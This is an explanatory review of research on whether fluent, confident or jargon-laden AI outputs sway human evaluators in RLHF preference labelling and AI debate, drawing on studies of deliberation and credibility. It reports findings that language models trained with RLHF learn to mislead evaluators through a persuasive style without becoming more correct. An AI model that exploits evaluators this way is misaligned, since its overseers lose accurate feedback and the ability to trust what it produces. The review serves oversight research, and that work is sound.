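# Whether persuasive AI outputs sway human evaluators in preference labelling and debate

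## What do people judge when they evaluate AI outputs?

In human evaluation of AI, people rate the outputs of AI systems or choose between them. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to find out which of their models is better and to produce training data for the next one. An evaluator is anyone who does this, such as a paid contractor, a chatbot user who clicks on the better of two replies, or a lawyer who marks a model's legal advice.

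Evaluators often cannot tell directly whether an AI output is correct. They can judge how it reads and check as much as their time and knowledge allow. That is enough for simple arithmetic, but much of a long contract's summary or a few hundred lines of code goes unchecked, and a wrong answer may read as well as a right one. The problem is clearest in preference labelling and debate. Preference labelling, in which people choose the better of two or more AI outputs, already shapes commercial models. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner, is a proposed way to supervise systems whose work people could not check unaided.

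### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

In preference labelling, a model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a question about whether two medicines are safe together, and an evaluator marks a preference between them. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common form as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows ties, but the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work does not. Developers then tend to reduce the mark to a binary signal, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", losing the finer grades.

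As Lambert points out, the answer labelled "chosen" is often just clearer, safer or less incorrect than the alternative, and in some pairs both answers are wrong. The label doesn't show whether the evaluator checked anything.

People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. The usual construction, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's book, takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs one number, the score $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, ties the scores to the choices:

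$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that evaluators will prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. If evaluators do pick A 73% of the time, the fitted difference is about 1, whether they picked A for its facts or for its confident tone.

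The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, traces the approach to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games and control robots using people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

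In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether an evaluator with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF raises the score directly. This should also raise approval, because the reward model imitates evaluators, but it improves correctness only as far as evaluators can recognise it. If evaluators tend to favour a confident tone when they cannot check the content, the reward model will score confident outputs higher, and the language model will produce more of them. Whether real labels have this flaw has to be tested, but nothing in the RLHF objective would filter it out.

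### Debate

Preference labelling asks for an evaluator who knows a good answer when shown one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a method for cases where that fails, because the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to find alone. Their idea was to have a second AI system look for the flaw. A person who decides such a contest is a judge, and the simplest version runs as follows:

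1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

The paper gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any one of these statements might have felt sure and been wrong. The debate is meant to continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

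A debate can be short because it follows a single line of dispute and ignores the rest. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one billion, which no judge could count by hand. She must also state how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is also false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half, Bob points again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over one number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can verify a single agent's answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to confirm. With optimal play on both sides, debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper offers the result as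 an analogy. The proof assumes a judge who never misjudges the last small step, whereas people sometimes do.

The proposal rests on what the paper calls its central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best strategy is to be honest, since an opponent can easily win by refuting a false statement. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold for some kinds of question but not others. They also list reasons for doubt. Judges may stick to what they already believe or fail to follow a technical exchange, and training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares the judge to a juror listening to expert witnesses and acknowledges that people might be poor judges. The paper's one formal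 experiment could not test how well people judge, because it used an image classifier as the judge.

### Consultancy and information asymmetry

A judge who reaches the right verdict after a debate might have reached it with only one adviser, so researchers need a comparison condition without an opponent to measure what the opponent adds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) calls this condition consultancy. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, chosen at random, and so defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, which keeps the total amount of argument per round equal.

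Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one evaluator faces one source that knows more and may not be honest. The comparison is harsh, because a model trained with RLHF might be right far more than half the time, and nobody instructs it to defend errors. But randomly assigning consultants to defend right or wrong answers makes the judge's skill easier to measure. A judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, so any accuracy above that comes from telling good arguments from bad ones.

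Debate experiments differ from the 2018 proposal in a similar way. In that proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue, so two honest debaters could agree. Experimenters instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, because they want to know who wins when one of them is lying.

Debate experiments also need a judge who knows less than the debaters. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at the tasks of interest, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning, by showing them a source that the judge cannot see. This is called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters, with hard comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters had the full story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short extracts,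 which the software marked as genuine quotations. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Outside knowledge doesn't help with fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. The experimenters could tell who was right because earlier readers with unlimited time had agreed on the answers.

Some debate experiments hide a story from the judge to stand in for a gap in ability. But a judge who hasn't read the story can understand a passage as soon as a debater quotes it, whereas a judge without the training to follow a proof gains little from seeing one of its lines. Success in these experiments is therefore good evidence that debate helps judges who lack information, but weaker evidence that it helps judges who lack ability, which is the problem debate was proposed to address.

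### Sway and legitimate persuasion

An AI can legitimately change an evaluator's mind. In a debate about who committed a theft, for example, a debater who presents the sentence naming the thief should win. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each tries to influence people. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and works only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information. This account builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which allows that a message can do both at once.

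It is hard to tell from a verdict what process led to it. Manipulation in the DeepMind sense is also deliberate, whereas a model might pick up a persuasive style from RLHF without planning to persuade anyone. Sway is a narrower notion that doesn't depend on intent. It is a change in an evaluator's verdict caused by how a case is presented, whichever side is correct. For example, evaluators are swayed if they change their verdict because the same evidence is put in more impressive vocabulary, but not if they change it because of new evidence.

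Average accuracy can hide the effect of a persuasive style. Suppose judges pick the correct side 70% of the time when both sides write plainly, and technical jargon raises the chance that they pick the side using it by ten percentage points. Accuracy is then 80% when the correct side uses jargon and 60% when the wrong side does. If each side uses jargon equally often, the average is still 70%, and a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that jargon has no effect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which uses debates about detective stories. They apply each rhetorical device sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect, and measure how far verdicts move towards the side using it.

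Presentation is sometimes hard to separate from substance. A well-ordered explanation can help an evaluator see what is true, and this effect of presentation does harm only if the same polish helps a false case about as much. Length is even harder to separate, because longer arguments usually contain more reasons. In Liu and colleagues' material, the wordier versions include one extra supporting reason.

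### Four measures

Most of the evidence on sway relies on four measures. The approval rate is the share of outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Accuracy is the share of their verdicts that are right, whether they accept a correct output or reject a wrong one, and the error rate is the share that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept. All four differ from the model's correctness, which is the share of its outputs that are correct.

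In an invented example, a model produces 100 outputs before RLHF and 100 after. Each set has 60 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, but the later set is more convincing.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 48 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 67% |
| Error rate | 24% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% |

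A developer who tracked only approval would report a gain of 15 points, even though evaluators have become worse at their task and accept twice as many wrong outputs. The false positive rate can rise because evaluators have grown more lenient generally, but then acceptance of correct outputs should rise to a similar degree. The first row shows it rising only from 80% to 85%.

Two models rarely fail on exactly the same questions, and some mistakes are harder to spot than others, so Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

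The measures fit some tasks better than others. In a debate with one correct answer, a judge who accepts the wrong side also rejects the right one, so accuracy is enough. Consultancy also needs the false positive rate, which is the share of dishonest consultants whom the judge believes. The accuracy of a preference label can be measured only if somebody knows independently which answer was better.

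### How much of the judging people still do

Language models now do a large part of this work. A model that evaluates outputs is called an AI judge, and in *Lecture 7*, from a 2026 course on training methods, Lambert reports that AI feedback has become the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since Lambert puts one human preference label at between one dollar and more than ten, and an AI label at under a cent. The leading companies have not made public exactly how they divide the work between people and models, but Lambert notes that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

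AI companies still buy human judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The feature also reports that the work is shifting from scoring answers towards writing detailed criteria for what a good answer contains. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that human judgements remain critical at every stage of training and oversight, and that their cognitive and social side has had strikingly little study.

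Cheap AI labels may also change which cases people judge. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending most comparisons to AI judges and the hard ones to people. If developers do this, their human evaluators will judge fewer comparisons, and a larger share of those will involve answers that are difficult to check.

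## Do articulate or experienced people dominate group deliberation?

Long before anyone hired people to compare AI answers, political scientists and jury researchers were asking whether articulate people get their way in deliberation, where people exchange reasons and reconsider their views in light of what they hear. Juries, town meetings and citizens' panels all depend on it. Supporters hope that the outcome is decided by what the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument", while critics suspect that the better speaker often wins.

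### The critics' argument

Habermas described a public sphere in which private citizens discuss common concerns as equals, regardless of rank. Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, objects that declaring status irrelevant "is not sufficient to make it so". She draws on historians who argue that the clubs and civic societies of France, England and Germany were a training ground for well-off men, who came to see themselves as fit to govern. French republicans also cultivated an austere way of speaking that they considered rational and manly, in deliberate contrast to the salons, where women had a larger role. On this account, the style that came to count as reasonable was that of well-off men.

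The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that the norms of deliberation favour calm, formal and general speech, which some people have practised far more than others. Suppose one participant says that a housing rule creates bad incentives, and another describes what the rule did to a neighbour. Both may be making the same point, but only the first sounds like an argument. According to Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Young also held that discussion rewards assertive speakers over tentative ones. Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), added that some citizens are better at putting their case in terms that others accept as reasonable. Since time is short, those who are most articulate and talk the most are likely to persuade the most people.

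Siu (2009), in *Look Who's Talking*, reports critics' argument that people from higher social classes will dominate because they have probably spent more time in deliberative settings and know more.

The argument that practised speakers dominate deliberation assumes that they talk more, that they give arguments of the approved kind, that listeners regard them as authorities, and that listeners eventually adopt their views. Each step needs its own evidence, because someone can talk for half the meeting, argue well and be remembered as influential without changing anybody's mind. Studies of deliberation often measure only one or two of these steps, and the results are rather different depending on whether they measure talking time, argument quality, perceived influence or actual change in opinion.

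### Talking time

The clearest evidence of unequal talking time comes from *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012), an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. It randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote. Each group had to choose a rule for redistributing the money its members would earn in a later task. The discussions had no moderator and lasted about 25 minutes on average. If everyone spoke equally, each person would account for 20% of the talking time.

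| Women in the group of five | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

In five-person groups deciding by majority rule, a lone woman spoke for well under an equal share of the time, and women reached an equal share only when they made up four of the five members. Under a unanimity rule, by contrast, the gap between men and women was small when there were few women and largest when there was only one man, who took up 29% of the conversation. Karpowitz and colleagues reason that requiring unanimity makes every vote count, which encourages whoever is in the minority to speak. Women in the minority then spoke for roughly an equal share of the time, while men in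 the minority spoke for more.

*Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, a later summary of this work for the Social Science Research Council, reports that in majority-rule groups where men outnumbered women, men also interrupted women more often with disapproval or a change of subject. Records from American school boards showed nearly the same inequality in talking time, so the inequality was not just a result of the laboratory setting.

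Jury research has similar findings. In the studies Siu reviews, most of them with mock juries, men spoke more than women, and jurors with more education, higher incomes or higher-status jobs spoke more than other jurors. The foreperson was almost always a man and usually had more education and a better job than the other jurors.

Deliberative Polls give different results. Organisers recruit a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material and divide them into small groups with a moderator. The groups question experts, and participants record their opinions in confidential questionnaires before and after the event. Siu studied five of these polls in the United States, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how many minutes they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. People with higher incomes spoke for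 longer in total but less often. In the discussions of health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of twenty minutes and white participants for thirteen.

*Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2021) examined 275 moderated sessions in which 1,609 people discussed policy by text chat, so nobody could be interrupted. Women posted about 8% fewer comments than men, but their comments were longer, and the difference in total words was not significant. Non-white participants wrote about 17% fewer words than white participants, and people over 65 wrote about 24% fewer than people under 30. Having a female moderator narrowed the gap between men and women, but only because men wrote less.

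Moderation doesn't guarantee equal speaking time. In May 2021, 664 young Americans, most of them students, took part in Shaping Our Future, an online Deliberative Poll moderated by software. They met in 116 groups over two days, and the average participant spoke eight or nine times a day. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White participants and those with more than an undergraduate education also spoke longer. But these characteristics, together with differences between the groups, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in speaking time.

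### Argument quality

Practised speakers do not always give better arguments, though this depends on how researchers define quality. Siu sorted statements by whether they gave no reason, one reason, or two or more. For example, "I support free trade" gives none, while "Free trade is harmful because it takes away jobs" gives one. Groups whose members knew more about the topic beforehand gave more reasons, but groups with more highly educated or more white members gave fewer. Siu suggests that people who expect others to take them seriously may feel less need to justify themselves. But this analysis compared whole groups, so it cannot show which members gave the reasons.

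The mock juries are another reason not to judge the quality of people's contributions by how much they say. More-educated jurors raised factual issues more often but contributed only slightly more facts.

In Shaping Our Future, men and white participants made a larger number of justified arguments, according to software that identified arguments in the transcripts. This is not good evidence that they argued better, because the number of arguments had a correlation of about 0.95 with talking time. The pattern was weaker on a measure of formal, analytical language. Men scored somewhat higher than women, and the least educated participants scored lower on the first day, but neither white participants nor the most educated had a clear advantage.

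Political experience matters more clearly. The Swiss canton of Glarus holds an annual assembly where any citizen can speak before the crowd votes by show of hands. In *When the people speak*, Gerber and Mueller (2018) coded all 492 speeches on contested proposals between 2000 and 2012. They rated the speeches on a scale from no justification to at least two complete justifications and an examination of the problem from several viewpoints. Holding political office was the strongest predictor of a sophisticated speech, ahead of gender and policy area. About a fifth of the speeches by ordinary citizens did not properly connect the demand to any reason.

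The study compares officials with unusually confident citizens, since most people at the assembly never speak. The gap between politicians and the average voter is probably wider. But many Glarus politicians hold office part-time, and the study cannot separate the effect of their practice from the effects of their better information or whatever led them to stand for election.

### Perceived influence

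After each discussion, Karpowitz and colleagues asked every participant to name the most influential member of the group. People who talked more received more votes. In the study's statistical model, a person who did 30% of the talking could expect nearly 80% more votes than an otherwise similar person who did 20%. Confidence in one's own speaking ability, measured beforehand, had no clear effect on votes once the model controlled for talking time.

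Votes followed the same pattern as talk. When women were a minority, a woman received the most votes in only 13% of majority-rule groups, against 25% of unanimous-rule groups. When women were a majority, this happened in 73% of majority-rule groups and 53% of unanimous-rule groups. With one or two women among five people, a woman would come first about 30% of the time by chance, so women in the minority did much worse than chance under majority rule and slightly worse under unanimity. No lone woman in a majority-rule group ever came first. Differences in talking time accounted for about 59% of the effect that group composition and decision rule had on the gap in votes.

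A reputation for influence may affect who leads the next meeting, but it is weak evidence of persuasion. Participants may name the person they remember hearing most, or one who said what the group was going to decide anyway. Karpowitz and colleagues partly addressed this by accounting for whether a person's initial preference matched the group's decision. They also said that they were studying authority, not whose preferences win.

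### Whose opinions change

The largest test of actual opinion change covers 21 Deliberative Polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. As most groups discussed several issues, Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, had 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue to examine. They placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after discussion, and looked for three kinds of change. Homogenization means that opinions within the group become less spread out. Polarization means that the group's average moves towards whichever end of the scale it was already nearer. Domination means that the average moves towards the initial views of members with a social advantage. They tested three advantages, namely being male, having above-median education and having above-median income, as well as all three together. For each group and issue, domination is

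$$D = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1) \times R$$

where $\bar{A}_1$ and $\bar{A}_2$ are the group's average opinion before and after discussion. $R$ is $+1$ if the advantaged members started above the group average and $-1$ if they started below it. A positive $D$ therefore means that the group moved in their direction.

In an invented group of ten, five advantaged members start with an average opinion of 0.8 and five disadvantaged members with 0.4, so the group average is 0.6. If it rises to 0.66, $D$ is $+0.06$. If the disadvantaged members move up by 0.1 and the advantaged members move down by 0.1, the average stays at 0.6 and $D$ is zero. $D$ shows which side moved further toward the other overall, so people can influence one another a great deal without any domination in this sense.

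Groups moved towards their advantaged members in 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. If those members regularly got their way, the figure would be well over half. The average value of $D$ never exceeded 0.015 in either direction. Homogenization, the opposite of polarization, occurred in 59.5% of cases, but the average loss of spread was tiny. The typical person's opinion moved by about 0.2 on the scale, so these small effects weren't simply due to participants refusing to change their opinions. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other by similar amounts.

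Siu found much the same in the five American polls. Groups moved towards the average male opinion 51.5% of the time, towards the opinion of high earners 52.6% of the time, and towards white participants' opinion 48.4% of the time. They moved towards the opinion of highly educated members slightly more often, at 54.2% on average, but the figure ranged from 44.8% in one poll to 71.4% in another. The low average therefore doesn't rule out domination by educated members on some topics. The two datasets probably overlap. Siu and James Fishkin, one of Luskin's co-authors, also both help to run the programme they are evaluating.

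In Shaping Our Future, the figures leaned slightly towards domination. Under eleven overlapping definitions of advantage, between 48% and 58% of cases counted as domination, and ten of the eleven figures were above half. Groups moved towards the initial opinion of their male members in 248 of 448 cases. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in forty. But the count includes the same groups several times, and eleven definitions were tested, so this is at most weak evidence of domination. Even taken at face value, the effect is much smaller than the regular domination that the critics predict.

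These tests concern social groups, but a persuasive person can belong to any of them, so Siu also tested whether people moved towards the views of whoever talked most. The analysis weighted each member's initial opinion by how much that person spoke, then tested whether the others shifted towards the weighted average. None of the five estimates was statistically significant, and only two were in the expected direction. However, all five come from two polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify speakers. With so little data, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

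Shaping Our Future compares each participant's initial opinion with that of the most expressive quarter of their group, based on talking time, number of turns, number of arguments and formal language. If expressive people sway others, participants who start further from them should move more towards them. This happened on one issue out of eight, ranked-choice voting. On another, a larger initial gap was associated with lower support for the proposal, and on the remaining six there was no clear overall effect. Less educated participants did seem to conform more on a regional minimum income and a wealth tax, but on funding for a climate corps they went the opposite way.

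The critics have more support from research on juries. In the research Siu reviews, jurors who made more remarks had more influence on the others. This correlation doesn't show that talking more caused the influence, because jurors with a strong case may both talk more and win more agreement. But Karpowitz and others reported in 2024 that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors, and that this altered verdicts.

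In the gender experiment, groups with more women reached decisions closer to women's preferences on redistribution when they used majority rule, according to SSRC. Women may have been more persuasive in these groups, but they also had more votes, so the decisions could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

In Glarus, a binding public vote decides the outcome. Gerber and Mueller studied 137 demands to reject, amend or delay what the cantonal parliament had proposed. Demands were more likely to succeed when their supporters argued better than the other side. An in-depth speech by an ordinary citizen in favour of a demand raised its predicted chance of success from about 10% to over 30%, if no politician gave an equally good speech against the demand. If one did, the chance fell back to about 10%. Neither the number of speakers on a side nor the share of politicians among them made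 a clear difference.

These results suggest that arguing well helps to win votes and that status alone does not. The estimates are very uncertain because excellent speeches by citizens were rare. The study is also observational, and a sound proposal is easier to defend well, so the crowd may have been responding to the merits that the speech conveyed rather than to the speaker's skill.

### Moderation and decision rules

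These studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Karpowitz and colleagues found that some participants talked more than others and that reputations were unequal, while Luskin and colleagues found no consistent shift towards the opinions of advantaged participants. Both findings can hold for the same people, and they nearly did in Shaping Our Future.

Deliberative Polls and juries also differ in how they are run. Siu gives much of the credit to moderators, whom the organisers train to draw out every participant and keep the tone courteous. Participants also receive briefing material and attend sessions with experts, so they don't depend on the best-informed person at the table. Luskin and colleagues put more weight on what the groups have to do. A Deliberative Poll doesn't ask its groups to agree on anything, discourages shows of hands, and collects final opinions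 in private. A jury has to reach a verdict, and its members often know how the others are leaning. Jurors may therefore give way to end the argument or avoid standing out, even if they remain unpersuaded.

No study here isolates the effect of moderation. Deliberative Polls also differ from juries and from the gender experiment in recruitment, information, task and privacy, and Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence on individual design features is scarce. Karpowitz and colleagues did isolate the decision rule, by assigning it at random. The rule clearly changes who talks and who seems influential, but the best rule depends on the group's gender balance, because unanimity helps outnumbered women but gives outnumbered men an even larger share of the speaking time.

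The person running the discussion can also influence the group. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found in 2006 that well-educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants in a public consultation in sub-Saharan Africa. A moderator who shares out speaking time fairly helps prevent domination, but one who steers the group towards a conclusion has the same advantage over participants as any other articulate person.

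### Articulateness apart from status

Most of this research uses status as a proxy for skill with words, and it is a poor one. In the Shaping Our Future poll, formal language correlated only weakly with talking time (0.16 on the first day and 0.08 on the second), so the people who spoke most were barely more polished than the others. Three of the four components of the poll's expressiveness measure were nearly interchangeable measures of how much people spoke. The poll's mixed results are therefore better evidence about talkative people than about eloquent ones.

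A speaker's status can affect how people receive an argument. In a 2021 experiment, Edana Beauvais found that identical arguments carried less authority when they appeared to come from a woman rather than a man. In real meetings, some of the apparent influence of articulate speech may be deference to the kind of person who usually speaks that way.

To measure the effect of articulateness itself, researchers would have to keep the speaker and the reasons the same and change only how well the speaker expresses them. None of the group studies did this. The Glarus study comes closest to testing argument skill, but speeches score higher on its scale for containing more and deeper reasons, which ought to persuade people.

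Another difficulty is that questions such as how to fund health care have no agreed answer, so when a group moves towards its most educated members, the size of the shift does not show whether the group was swayed by their manner or learned something from them. To tell these apart, researchers need questions with known answers, so they can check whether a well-phrased mistake wins more support than a clumsily phrased one. This is easier to do with written AI answers, which also have no human speaker whose gender, class or confidence could affect the result.

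## Why might an evaluator take a fluent argument for a correct one?

A person who compares two AI answers usually works alone, reading text on a screen, with no interruptions or group vote. This setting has no direct counterpart to the unequal talking time that Karpowitz and colleagues measured in groups of five, or to deference to a foreperson or an official.

A speaker's accent can also affect how listeners respond to technical language. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, Americans heard a speaker with either a standard American or a Hispanic accent, who either used or avoided technical terms. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, but it lowered the credibility only of the speaker with the Hispanic accent. A written AI answer has no accent, so evaluators can't penalise its jargon on that basis.

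The remaining cues are how confident the text sounds, how polished it is, and whether its vocabulary suggests an expert. The title of *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* indicates that an author's academic credentials make a science text more believable. An AI has no degree, so any impression of expertise has to come from its wording. Someone in a group may also spot a mistake that an evaluator working alone misses.

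*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) reports that people tend to trust text more when it is readable, grammatical and clearly structured. This habit is sensible if human authors who write carefully are also careful with facts. Language models weaken that connection because they can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one.

The effect of polish on a verdict depends on the task. An evaluator who has to accept or reject a single answer may accept more answers when they are polished, including more wrong ones. An evaluator who compares two equally polished answers has to check the content or rely on smaller differences in tone or length. An articulate opponent in a debate may therefore cancel a debater's advantage, whereas a consultant has no opponent to do so.

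The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people reason better when they evaluate arguments than when they produce them, so outcomes improve as debate and conflict between opinions increase. This is a reason to expect an opponent to help in debate, as long as the judge can follow the arguments well enough to evaluate them.

### Fluency and confidence

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Readers feel this ease immediately, while accuracy takes work to establish, and they often treat ease as a sign of accuracy. Repetition is a standard way to demonstrate this, because a claim is easier to process the second time. The first experiment in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* used 16 claims about the climate, eight typical of climate scientists and eight typical of sceptics, with half of each set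 true. Participants saw some claims twice and others once, and repetition increased belief even in claims that went against their own view.

The researchers analysed only 52 of the 99 people who completed the experiment. They excluded 20 for looking up the answers and 27 for failing a check meant to catch bots. The first exclusion limits the result to people who hadn't looked up the answers.

Simple wording is a more relevant source of fluency for AI text. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) compared simple, GPT-written summaries of scientific papers with more complex originals from the journal *PNAS*. In one study, readers rated the scientists' credibility at 4.72 on average after reading the simple version and 4.47 after the complex one. In another, the ratings were 4.81 and 4.73, a gap small enough to be chance. The benefit of simplicity was therefore modest at best, and some of it may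 be justified, because readers can better judge a summary they understand.

People also tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works tolerably well among acquaintances, because confident people are often right and lose credibility if they are repeatedly wrong. An evaluator who sees an AI answer once, without knowing which model wrote it, has no record of past accuracy to go on.

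AI systems can also make a text sound surer than its evidence warrants. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers had AI systems pass two scientific texts, one hedged and one assertive, along a chain, then asked readers to rate the originals and the versions at step 101. Readers rated the later versions' level of confidence as more appropriate, with scores rising from 3.72 to 4.74 for the hedged text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive one. Ratings of credibility and trust also rose for both texts.

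So many retellings change more than a text's tone, so this isn't a clean test of the confidence heuristic. The later versions also didn't make readers more willing to use artificial sweeteners, the one practical decision the study covered. But that result offers little reassurance about preference labelling, because choosing the better answer is more like rating a text's credibility than changing one's diet.

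### Technical vocabulary

Liu and colleagues describe a "pro-jargon bias", in which people take technical or professional-sounding language as evidence of rigour even when it adds no information. Fluency alone cannot explain this bias, because jargon makes text harder to read and would then always reduce its credibility. Liu and colleagues cite *The power of technical language* (2025), in which Berrios, Hu and Vaid examine whether jargon affects the credibility of misinformation.

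*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on when jargon helps, from nine experiments with 6,698 people. The first three, with over 700 participants each, covered three kinds of explanation. A circular explanation only restates what it is supposed to explain, for example that some candy gives off light when crushed because someone has crushed it. A complete explanation sets out each step between cause and effect, and a minimal one falls in between. Participants read each explanation in plain words, with jargon added, or with jargon in place of some of the plain words. The jargon for the candy included colliding "charged leptons".

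| Explanation | Change in satisfaction: jargon added | Change in satisfaction: jargon replacing plain words | Change in comprehensibility: jargon added | Change in comprehensibility: jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

*\* Not statistically distinguishable from no change.*

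Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. The largest gain, 0.68 points, was a little over a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. Circular explanations with jargon still scored about 3.5 at most, while complete ones without jargon scored at least 4.4.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that laypeople notice when a circular explanation leaves something out, but assume that an unfamiliar term supplies the missing step. Participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, which partly explained why they found them more satisfying. Jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying, so apparent expertise can't be the whole reason. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect as real ones, so participants weren't learning anything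 from the terms.

If evaluators of AI outputs react in the same way, training on their approval would reward jargon most in the answers with the least content. But other studies suggest that jargon often makes writing less persuasive. In an experiment with 650 people, Bullock and colleagues (2019) found that it made text harder to process and increased resistance to persuasion. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026), a lesson for trial lawyers, describes jargon as "just friction" to jurors and says clear language is persuasive partly because it shows that the speaker isn't hiding behind fancy words. However, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that avoiding jargon can make an author seem less expert.

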